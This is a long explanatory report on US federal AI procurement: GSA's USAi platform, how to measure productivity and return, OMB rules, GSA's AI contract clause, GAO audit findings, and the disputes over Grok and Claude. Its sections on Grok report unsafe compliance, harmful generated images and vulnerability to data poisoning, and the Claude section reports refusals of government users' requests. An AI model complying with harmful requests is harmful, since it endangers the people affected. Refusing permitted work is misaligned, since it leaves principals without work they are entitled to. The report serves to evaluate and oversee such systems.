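GSA planned to study the effect of USAi on its own staff before it opened the platform to others. In its *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025), GSA asked how AI tools affect employees' productivity, what effect training has, and what prevents responsible use. It listed interviews, surveys and records of prompts as possible sources. GSA acknowledged that employees may say what they think others want to hear, and planned to check the surveys against the other sources. But it did not mention a comparison group. Without one, these sources are only weak evidence about productivity, because they can show that staff use USAi constantly and like it, but not how much staff would have done without it.

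The same problem arises in another part of the plan, where GSA wanted to use AI to summarise ten years of protests by companies that had lost contracts, and to estimate the time and money this would save. GSA also wrote that the work would be difficult without AI because of the labour involved. If staff would never have read all those protests by hand, using AI does not save the hours that reading them would have taken. The benefit is whatever GSA learns from the summaries, which might help it prevent some protests.

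For other agencies, the main source of evidence is usage data. Whitman told Nextgov/FCW in February 2026 that this data was among the most valuable information USAi generates, and that agencies get full access to it, unlike with many commercial products. He also said that GSA documents agencies' feedback and was setting up a board of their representatives. He wanted a steering committee in place before GSA produced a "State of the Union" of USAi, and hoped to work with academics. The promised public report on USAi's first six months had not yet been published, and GSA was considering giving agencies more time to try the tools because of the 43-day government shutdown in 2025.

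Heavy use of a tool can have good or bad causes. Suppose the benefits agency's northern office sends three prompts for every letter and its southern office sends one. The northern caseworkers may be asking useful follow-up questions, or the tool's first summaries may leave things out. Their manager may also have told everyone to use the tool. Use can even rise because the tool creates work, for example if staff start sending each other longer memos and then need them summarized. Light use is just as hard to interpret, because a tool that answers one important question a week may be more useful than one that rewrites fifty emails.

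Telemetry is still useful to an agency. It shows which offices never took up the tool and so may need training or have work that the tool doesn't suit. It also shows what people use the tool for, which is often different from what the agency planned. A sudden rise in repeated questions after a model update is a sign that something has gone wrong. Cost records show whether a few automated tasks are using most of the budget.

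It becomes much more informative when the agency links it to records of the work itself. Suppose half of the offices get the tool in January, and their caseworkers go from 30 letters a week to 34. That looks like a gain of four. But the offices still waiting for the tool also improve, from 30 to 33, because the agency has introduced a simpler form. The estimated effect of the tool is

$$(34 - 30) - (33 - 30) = 1$$

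letter a week. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both sets of offices would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The assumption is safer if the agency chooses by lottery which offices go first. Many agencies introduce software in stages anyway, so they could do this with little extra effort.

Counts of letters don't show whether the summaries were right. Caseworkers' edits are a poor guide, because a summary may be unedited either because it was perfect or because nobody read it. The agency could instead have experienced staff check a random sample of summaries against the original letters each month. If 8 summaries out of 200 contain a serious error, the estimated rate is 4%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way. A sample of that size is enough to notice a very high error rate, but the agency would need about 550 summaries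 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 4% to 8%. It should draw each sample promptly, since its copy of USAi may keep full prompts and answers for only 30 days.

Agencies can use USAi to check for model drift, a decline in performance over time. According to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*, agencies can rerun evaluations as often as they like, and the results include how likely a model is to disclose information it shouldn't. GSA had not recommended how often to check. Whitman said its guidance would be "kind of a platitude" until GSA understood the particular use.

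He is right that how much drift is acceptable depends on the work, but a simple default would still help small agencies, such as rerunning the tests after every model update and at least once a quarter. Agencies should also add fresh letters each time, because repeating the old questions can reveal a change in the model but not its poor handling of a new benefit that claimants have started to write about.

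### Return on investment

At a conference in May 2026, nine months after USAi's launch, Whitman said that GSA had not worked out how to calculate the platform's return on investment, which he called "the big issue that we're facing", FedScoop reported. He described questions about effectiveness, efficiency savings and the effect on public services as "very open", but added that "we know something is there". He pointed to adoption as the success. FedScoop also cited a Deloitte survey of 1,850 leaders around the world, in which only 6% could establish the return on a use of AI within a year.

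Return on investment is the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost. The benefit is hard to estimate. Suppose an agency handles 50,000 letters a year and spends $100,000 on access, training and support for an AI tool over that time, or $2 a letter. If a caseworker's time costs $40 an hour, the tool has to save 3 minutes a letter to pay for itself. Saving 6 minutes would be worth $4 a letter, for a return of 100%.

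If the trial with 175 people in each group finds a saving of exactly 6 minutes, the 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 10.2 minutes. The agency can then be fairly confident that the tool saves time, but much less confident that it is worth the money, because the lower end of the interval is below the break-even point of 3 minutes. If the true saving is 6 minutes, a trial would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a saving of 3 minutes or less. An agency should therefore work out its break-even point before it decides how large a trial to run.

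Even then, the $4 is staff time, not money returned to the budget. The agency gains if caseworkers decide more claims, work less overtime or make fewer mistakes, and it should measure those results directly where it can. It also has to subtract the cost of any new errors. If the tool led to one extra wrongful refusal in every 1,000 letters, and each cost $1,000 in appeals and staff time, that would reduce the benefit by $1 a letter and the return from 100% to 50%. This excludes the claimant's loss during the months without payment, which would not appear in the agency's accounts.

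The best time to compare staff who have a model with staff who don't is while access is still cheap and some staff don't have it yet. Discounts expire, and the British surveys suggest that staff who have reorganised their work around a tool are reluctant to give it up. But an agency that pays almost nothing for a model may see little reason to spend money on a trial.

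## What the purchasing rules require and what auditors found

Agencies have their own duties to test AI, regardless of what GSA and CAISI produce. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set out these duties in three memoranda: M-25-21 on using AI, M-25-22 on buying it, and M-26-04 on political bias in language models. A new GSA contract clause took effect in October 2026 and gives agencies some of the rights they need to run tests. Federal auditors had reported in April that agencies found testing difficult and rarely recorded what they learned.

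### The three memoranda

OMB issued M-25-21 and M-25-22 on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test an AI system before putting it to a high-impact use. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights or safety, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GSA officials told GAO, which reports to Congress, that high-impact uses also need continued monitoring after an agency buys the system.

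The benefits agency's summarising tool could be high-impact or low-impact, depending on how caseworkers use it. The summary is probably a principal basis for the decision if they decide a claim from it alone, but probably not if they read the whole letter first. Caseworkers could stop opening the letters without the agency noticing, so an agency that treats the tool as low-impact should check from time to time how often they still read them.

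M-25-22, which covers purchasing, says agencies should test a proposed system before awarding a contract and should be able to monitor and evaluate it regularly for as long as they use it. For independent evaluations, agencies should choose test data that the vendor can't access and that is as close as possible to what the system will handle in real use.

In its summary of the memorandum, GAO says agencies are only "encouraged" to test a system before an award, but "should" get an official's authorization before deploying it and oversee how it performs. An agency that buys a tool for low-impact work without testing it first has therefore not clearly broken a rule, though the purchase may be unwise.

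For agencies that do test, the instructions on data are more demanding. A public benchmark meets neither condition. GSA's admission tests for USAi may meet the first if GSA keeps its questions secret, but they can't meet the second for every agency at once.

M-26-04 carries out a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of its contract clause, states these principles as contract requirements. Under the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, it must be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not slant its answers toward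 "ideological dogmas". The draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of such dogmas.

An agency can test for the first principle with questions that have known answers and questions that nobody can answer yet. The second is harder to test because testers must first agree on what a neutral answer is. One tester might expect a model to give both parties' views on a tax proposal, while another might expect only the estimated effect on revenue.

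The memoranda still shaped federal purchasing in 2026. GAO treated M-25-21 and M-25-22 as current policy in April. The evidence for M-26-04 is less direct. GSA's autumn version of the clause still mentions the unbiased AI principles, and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, pointed out in October that the order behind those principles still limited what GSA could remove. Such rules can change quickly, however. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the previous administration's two memoranda on the same subjects.

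### How GSA's contract clause developed

OMB's memoranda bind agencies but not companies. If an agency wants to run hundreds of automated tests on a vendor's live system, or to see the vendor's own test results, the contract has to allow it. GSA wrote clause 552.239-7001 to put such terms into the contracts it manages.

GSA released the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 along with a planned update of its Multiple Award Schedule, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The schedule is a catalogue of contracts with negotiated prices that agencies across government can order from. Companies asked for more time to comment. On 19 March, the day after it announced the agreement with CAISI, GSA moved the deadline from 20 March to 3 April and left the clause out of the update, according to *GSA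 Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August.

At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets the agency apply a new policy before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or, after another round of public comment, makes it a permanent regulation. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November.

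| Subject | March draft | Version issued in the autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language-model products that the government buys, including document and office tools |
| Government testing | Automated tests of the live system at any time | Automated tests |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
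| Notice that a change has made the system worse | Within seven days | Within seven days |
| Suspension | Until the company fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Company's share of the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | All reasonable costs, if it broke the principles | At most 25% of the affected order |

### What the clause demands

The March draft allowed the government to test a system "as deployed and configured for government users", using the government's own benchmarks, and required the company to supply the tools to run them automatically. An agency could therefore test the product its staff use, with the vendor's filters and hidden instructions in place. GSA, by contrast, begins its admission tests without a system prompt. Tests under the draft could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose.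 The issued clause keeps the right to run automated assessments on all of these.

The draft also classed the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which companies may not use to train models. The benefits agency needs this protection for its test letters, so it should check that its contract includes it.

**Disclosure.** Under the March draft, a company had to list the AI systems it used within 30 days of winning a contract. On request, it also had to provide existing documents on topics such as known biases, limitations and performance, and anything the agency needed for the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires. For systems that reason, search or act over several steps, the company had to summarise the steps, say which model handled the request and why, and give the sources.

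The rule on naming the model could be particularly useful to testers because some products send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. If the benefits agency tested such a product on short letters and then used it on long ones, it might be relying on a model it had never tested.

**Changes to a model.** The draft told companies to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model before retiring the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The issued version appears to keep some form of this term. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends the clause to private buyers, describes the issued version as combining notice of changes, access to the successor model and testing by the buyer.

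A month is long enough for an agency to run both models on the same 480 letters, roughly the number needed to detect a four-point difference in the earlier example, if it already has the letters and a marking scheme. A month is far too short to organise a trial with hundreds of caseworkers. Agencies that want to use the month will have to prepare their tests before a company announces a new model.

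Under the issued clause, a company must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. This means the notice can arrive after the change. An agency that receives a million letters a year handles about 19,000 a week, so if an update doubled the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%, staff might receive about 380 more summaries with serious errors before they were notified. The company might also send no notice if it honestly judged that the update had improved its model overall, even if the new version was worse at reading handwritten appeals. The notice is therefore no substitute for rerunning the agency's own tests after an update.

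**Neutrality.** The issued clause no longer lists the two principles or bans companies from building "partisan or ideological judgments" into their models. It calls for reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. But companies must still provide documents and test methods related to the unbiased AI principles when the government asks, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*.

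### What companies and campaigners objected to

The March draft said that a system "must not refuse" to answer because of the company's own discretionary policies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* points out that this conflicted with the draft's demand for truthful answers, since companies often make a model refuse questions that it can't answer reliably. If the benefits agency asked a model to predict whether a claimant was lying, for instance, a refusal would probably be the most accurate response. A ban on refusals would also have made commercial test results less useful, because the product might have been tested with filters that the company had to remove for its government customers.

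Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA dropped the ban in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA also withdrew a licence to use a company's system "for any lawful Government purpose", protected trade secrets from the documentation rules, and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. The second draft covered fewer contracts, but PilieroMazza (2026) judged its obligations "far more detailed and enforceable" for the companies still covered.

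Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the June draft drew more than 75 comments. Many concerned products that combine the work of several companies. For example, the benefits agency might buy one firm's case-management software, which uses another firm's language model. Palantir, which sells such platforms, called it irrational to hold the platform's seller responsible for a model it doesn't control. Nvidia worried that the duties could instead fall on the publisher of an open model who never sees any government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose the intermediate steps.

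Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no independent authority to make one for the whole government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement is also an interested party, since its members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts, according to its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Even so, the objection about control is a good one, because a seller can't promise something that only another company can deliver.

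GSA accepted part of it. Under the issued clause, the main contractor remains responsible for compliance, but it has to pass its duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it must make its "best efforts" to vet them. The contractor doesn't have to pass down the rules on foreign control for models whose weights, code and training data are all public. This exemption doesn't cover models with only public weights, which include most well-known "open" models.

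The agency can avoid much of this dispute by running its own tests. If the finished product omits appeal deadlines, the agency can reject or suspend it without first working out whether the model's developer or the platform's seller caused the error.

Civil liberties groups were most concerned about the political terms. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that testing models for bias was sensible, but that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared officials could use the phrase to reject companies over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the issued clause still left some room for political misuse, but less than the drafts had.

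Secret tests would increase that risk. Under the March draft, the government didn't have to disclose its test data or methods. An agency could keep its questions secret and still publish its definition of a neutral answer, with a few examples. Companies could then see what the agency expected, and outsiders could see whether it applied the same standard to every company.

The clause gives agencies the right to test but doesn't require them to. Agencies with older contracts may not have that right, because contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to an existing contract. An agency that ordered a chatbot through a OneGov deal before October should check its terms before planning a test.

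### How GAO carried out its audit

GAO worked on its audit from October 2024 to April 2026. It interviewed officials at GSA and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. At Commerce it looked mainly at NIST's work for the whole government. At the other four agencies it examined 13 AI purchases in depth, along with 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025.

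GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common a problem is across the government. All the contracts also predate OMB's 2025 memoranda, so the audit is better evidence of the difficulties agencies had before the new rules than of how well the rules work.

The auditors grouped agencies' difficulties into six areas and reported that all five agencies faced all six. They had selected the problems that most of the agencies raised, then checked whether the others had them too. Officials may be more willing to confirm a problem that an auditor names than to raise it themselves. The finding is still good evidence that the problems are widespread among these agencies, but it doesn't show that all five consider them equally serious.

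One of the six areas was testing. Officials at all five agencies had trouble choosing methods for testing AI before and after an award, because the systems are varied and complex and need repeated tests. Officials at NIST, the government's measurement agency, said that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist. If so, GSA can't simply adopt one for USAi. CAISI has promised methods and guidelines that agencies can adapt, which is more realistic than a single federal test.

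A shortage of specialists makes the choice harder. The purchase most like the benefits agency's was Automated Decision Support, a system that helps the Department of Veterans Affairs assess claims for benefits. Officials there told GAO that they struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. An agency without enough expertise may judge vendors by what is easy to compare, such as price and public scores.

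Slow purchasing can also make test results outdated. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said some contracts take two years to award. If the department tested a model at the start, the vendor would probably have replaced it several times by the end. Agencies that buy this slowly need to repeat their tests just before the award and again once the system arrives.

Some agencies tested AI systems before committing much money. Officials on Maven, a Defense Department programme that uses AI to find potential targets in satellite and aerial images, gave small contracts to several vendors and tried their systems before making larger purchases. They had learned from earlier contracts, which lacked clear requirements, that they could not hold vendors to unwritten standards. GSA told the auditors that it was running reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, and that repeated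 tests helped it judge whether new versions justified their often much higher prices.

### FEMA's missing right to a test

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. A new, tailored contract would have taken too long for FEMA to meet its deadlines, so FEMA ordered the system through an existing contract on GSA's Schedule. This limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA had retired the project by February 2026, though GAO doesn't link the retirement to the missing tests.

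FEMA's choice was reasonable given its deadlines, and more agencies will probably face the same choice. Since 2025, the White House has directed agencies to buy commercial products where they can and to consolidate common purchases through GSA. Agencies will therefore buy more of their AI on terms that someone else negotiated. If those terms don't provide for testing, an agency may not find out until it needs a test.

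GSA's clause closes part of this gap by putting a right to test into the shared contract in advance. But FEMA wanted the vendor to do the testing and use the results to improve the product. The clause mainly lets the government run its own tests, which requires staff, test data and a marking scheme. An agency that needs a vendor to test and improve a feature should still write that into its order, with a measure of success. For the benefits agency, this might be the share of summaries that include every deadline in the letter.

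### Lessons that agencies did not record

M-25-22 also directs agencies to share what they learn about buying AI through an online repository that GSA runs. GAO found that four agencies, including GSA, were not ready to do so because they did not systematically record lessons from their purchases, and none of their policies required them to.

The Department of Veterans Affairs tried SoKat, a system that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. It dropped the system in January 2023, before full deployment, because SoKat did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. A test before deployment should reveal this kind of problem, but officials did not document the lessons, even though the department has several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

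FEMA made a similar mistake with a system that assessed damaged buildings from aerial images. Staff noticed that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of homes, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not keep a record. FEMA later extended its use of the vendor by 12 months, so other staff could have relied on the system without knowing its weaknesses. FEMA has since retired this project too.

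A record of the failure would have been useful to many agencies besides FEMA, since any agency that buys image analysis needs to ask whether the training images resemble its own. One page listing the task, model version, test data, errors and final decision would be enough for another agency to decide whether to repeat the test.

GAO recommended that the four agencies change their policies to require such records, and all four agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. The auditors reviewed the policies in effect in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for aligning them with M-25-22, so some may have improved before the audit came out.

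### Which of these problems the partnership addresses

| Difficulty GAO found | What the agreement between GSA and CAISI offers |
|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | Some help: CAISI advises GSA, and other agencies are to get guidelines and checklists |
| Rights over data and intellectual property | Nothing announced; GSA's clause covers this |
| Slow purchasing and unsuitable contracts | Little directly, though agencies can reach models that GSA has already tested through USAi |
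| Unclear requirements and contract terms | Some help, if the guidelines show agencies how to turn a need into a measurable standard |
| Testing before and after an award | Direct help with methods, hands-on tests and measurement in use |
| Unpredictable prices and total costs | Nothing announced, though better tests would show what a dearer model adds |

The agreement most directly addresses the difficulty with testing. It also helps with the shortage of experts, since CAISI's advice to GSA can benefit every agency on USAi. Neither GSA nor NIST promised in March to collect agencies' test results or lessons. GSA could collect them in the repository it already runs, and CAISI's guidelines would be better if they drew on real failures such as FEMA's.

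Sharing tests could save a great deal of work. Suppose a thorough evaluation of one model takes 400 hours, of which 300 go on security, general accuracy and bias, and 100 on an agency's own documents. If 20 agencies each did all of it, they would spend 8,000 hours. If GSA did the common part once and each agency did only its own part, the total would be

$$300 + 20 \times 100 = 2{,}300$$

hours, a saving of about 71%. The real saving would be smaller, since some of the common work depends on how an agency sets up the model.

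M-25-22's advice on test data still applies to the remaining 100 hours, which no shared test can replace. If caseworkers will rely on the summaries to decide claims, M-25-21 requires the agency to test that use before it starts, regardless of the model's USAi score.

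## Two disputed decisions: Grok and Claude on USAi

A model is supposed to reach USAi by passing GSA's tests, but other factors can also decide whether agencies get to use it. In September 2025 GSA arranged for agencies to buy xAI's Grok for 42 cents, yet it reportedly kept Grok off USAi, largely for safety reasons. In February 2026 it removed Anthropic's Claude from USAi and its main supply catalogue on the President's order, without citing any test. Claude returned after a court injunction a month later.

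### Grok's first review

GSA staff met xAI representatives on 4 June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. In July Grok produced antisemitic replies, and Wired later reported that a planned deal between GSA and xAI had fallen through because of them. USAi opened in August without any Grok models. A GSA spokesperson said that a model's absence did not mean GSA had excluded it, and that the pace of approvals depended partly on how ready each company was.

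GSA's AI safety team then examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from the agency's data scientists. They tried to reproduce the reported behaviour, looked for systematic bias and tried to find the cause, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The team gave its results to the Office of the Chief Data Officer, which decided that Grok 4 was acceptable within the team's guidelines. The official gave no scores and did not explain the guidelines, which may have allowed any use of Grok 4 or only use behind GSA's own filters and instructions.

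The OneGov deal followed on 25 September. It offered agencies Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per organisation for 18 months, until March 2027, according to GSA (2025). xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies set up the models. GSA's announcement did not mention the safety review. The official had named only Grok 3 and Grok 4 as the models tested, so GSA either tested Grok 4 Fast without saying so or relied on its similarity to Grok 4.

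Grok's 42-cent price is far less than the cost of checking it. If the benefits agency spent 100 hours testing Grok on the agency's own letters, at $40 an hour, the test would cost $4,000, about 9,500 times the price of access. The test would still be worth doing, because a summary that omits an appeal deadline does the same harm however cheap the model was.

### The warning of February 2026

Five months after the deal, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that a GSA team had sent senior officials a much less favourable assessment. The team wrote that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to unusual cases. People familiar with the matter said that Grok was still not on USAi, largely because of safety concerns.

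Unsafe compliance means doing what a user asks when the model should refuse. An unguarded configuration is presumably one without a protective system prompt or filters, as in the first of GSA's admission tests. If so, the warning matters most to agencies that write their own instructions for Grok. It could also be consistent with the September decision, which may have been based on the assumption that guardrails would be in place. Alternatively, the team may have used harder tests the second time or tested a newer version of Grok.

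Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal that GSA evaluated all frontier models rigorously, including xAI's. He said the agency had "followed established procedures" in this case and was determined to keep the process on schedule. His statement doesn't contradict the team's finding, but it suggests that the review was still going on five months after agencies could start buying Grok.

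The evidence that safety concerns kept Grok off USAi is fairly good, but it comes from unnamed people. A model can be missing for other reasons. OpenAI's models were on the platform in September, but the Journal later found only those from Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the summer of 2025, Grok's absence might also have been related to the public quarrel between Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and President Trump. That explanation is less convincing for February 2026, when GSA officials had recently been told to put xAI's logo on the USAi website. They added the logo but not the models. Any political pressure by then was probably to include Grok.

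Grok was probably still missing from USAi in late 2026. In November, the platform's description of its API named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as suppliers, but not xAI. GSA does not appear to have announced an approval or a final rejection. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon had added Grok to its own platform, GenAI.mil, by September 2026.

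### The argument over suspending Grok

Critics wanted the government to stop using Grok entirely, whether or not it was on USAi. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made the fullest case after Grok produced sexualised images of women and apparent children around the start of 2026. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok made about 3 million such images in a few days. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and Malaysia and Indonesia restricted the chatbot.

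In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch argues that the government's own rules justify a suspension. The White House budget office's guidance requires agencies to reassess an approved AI system when new evidence of risk appears, and to stop using it if they can't reduce the risk enough. In Branch's view, the evidence against Grok had reached that point, and more than 30 organisations had warned the White House months earlier. Branch adds that a suspension would need no new law and would not be a punishment, and that agencies could lift it once xAI had shown that the model was safe.

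Musk responded to criticism of the images by saying that Grok makes them only when users ask, that he knew of no naked images of minors, and that the company fixes faults immediately. In Branch's view, Musk conceded the main point, because a system whose users can easily get around its safeguards is not under control.

The argument for reassessment is strong because a September review could not have considered the failures in December and January, which were serious enough to justify another look. The case for suspending every federal use is weaker. The duty to end a use when its risks can't be reduced comes from the rules on high-impact AI, so it clearly covers a system that helps decide benefit claims but not one that tidies up meeting notes. Most of Branch's evidence also concerns images that the public made with xAI's consumer products. That evidence is a reason to distrust the company's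 safety work, but it is little help in estimating how often Grok 4 misreads a letter. The GSA team's finding is more relevant to agencies because the team was assessing Grok for government use.

Branch also considers the objection that all language models have flaws and that singling out Grok is unfair. He answers that other models' problems don't excuse Grok's failures. That is true of a model that falls below a minimum standard, but a buyer choosing between models still has to compare them. Published results from GSA's common tests would have let agencies see whether Grok was much worse or only slightly worse than its rivals.

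In one of Branch's examples, the Energy Department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. The department's inventory still listed the pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". A pilot can be a sensible part of testing if staff treat it as a trial and keep the work low-risk, but it is harder to defend if they are already relying on the answers.

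Officials made a case for Grok too. When GSA announced the deal, Gruenbaum said wide access to advanced models was essential to an efficient and accountable government. A Pentagon spokesman called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies, and xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Some officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, according to the Journal. A model that readily follows instructions may suit war games but not a benefits office, so it is reasonable to judge Grok separately for each use.

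The general arguments for access don't address the safety finding, though. Agencies already had several other advanced models at similar prices, so adding Grok helped only where it could do something better than those models. The Journal's sources also said that recent government tests had found Grok more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system draws on. They described a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 that found security concerns particular to Grok. That review covered a much older model, but the sources said it discouraged parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, so a test result can influence buyers without binding them.

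### Why GSA removed Claude

The dispute over Claude began with contract terms. Anthropic barred national security customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

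The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA administrator Edward Forst said the agency stood with the President in "rejecting attempts to politicize" national security work, and that building secure AI required "alignment" and "trust". GSA gave no test result as a reason. Gruenbaum said Anthropic's OneGov deal was also over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*.

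Civilian agencies had been using Claude for non-military work. Axios reported that staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could ask it questions, the government's personnel office had a pilot, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used it to help plan a drive on Mars. If the benefits agency had built its summarising tool on Claude through USAi, it would have had to find a replacement at once. An agency that had kept its test letters, and had scored a second model on them when it first chose Claude, would have had some idea of what it would lose by switching. Others would have had to guess or start testing from scratch.

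The Pentagon explained its reasons more fully over the following weeks. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, cited Anthropic's refusal to permit all lawful uses and its ability to change the model's safeguards and weights. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

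Testing could have answered part of this. The Pentagon could give Claude several hundred lawful military tasks and count how many it refuses. But testing the current version can't establish how the company will change the next one. The Pentagon could test each new version before installing it and reject unwelcome changes, but that might leave it with an old model. The government's objection was therefore partly about the supplier's future conduct, which can be a legitimate concern for a buyer even when a model scores well.

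Those concerns are much weaker for civilian agencies. A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't affect a caseworker who wants a letter summarised. The government might still want to use all of its buying power against a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms, much as OneGov uses it to get discounts. That would be a reason to remove Claude from USAi, but one unrelated to how well Claude works there.

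### The court rulings and Claude's return

On 26 March a federal court in California temporarily blocked the President's directive. GSA withdrew its announcement and said it would restore Anthropic's technology to its status before 27 February, including on the supply schedule. The agency cited the injunction as its reason and did not mention any new test.

Judge Rita Lin made a final ruling in the same case on 27 August. She found that the government had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The ruling permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal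 government (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

A month later, on 25 September, Anthropic lost a separate case when the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk and had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It accepted that Anthropic's motives might be good but held that they made no legal difference.

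The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Lin set aside a designation made under an older procurement statute that defines supply chain risk narrowly. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one made under a 2018 law with a broader definition, and said it did not dispute her reading of the narrower one. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law was meant to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a company that openly enforces its own contract. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, complained that the decision widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors with less certainty.

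Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. For now, civilian agencies can use Claude but the military can't. The label also covers the Pentagon's contractors, so a contractor with military work might be reluctant to offer Claude to the civilian agencies it supplies with AI.

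GSA and Anthropic meanwhile resumed business. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that the original $1 deal was in force again by September and that Anthropic had extended it to 31 October. On 27 October GSA announced a broader agreement that gives agencies a 40% discount with no minimum purchase. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says that the discount also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and that the number of weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February. If that figure is right, the ban did little lasting damage to demand.

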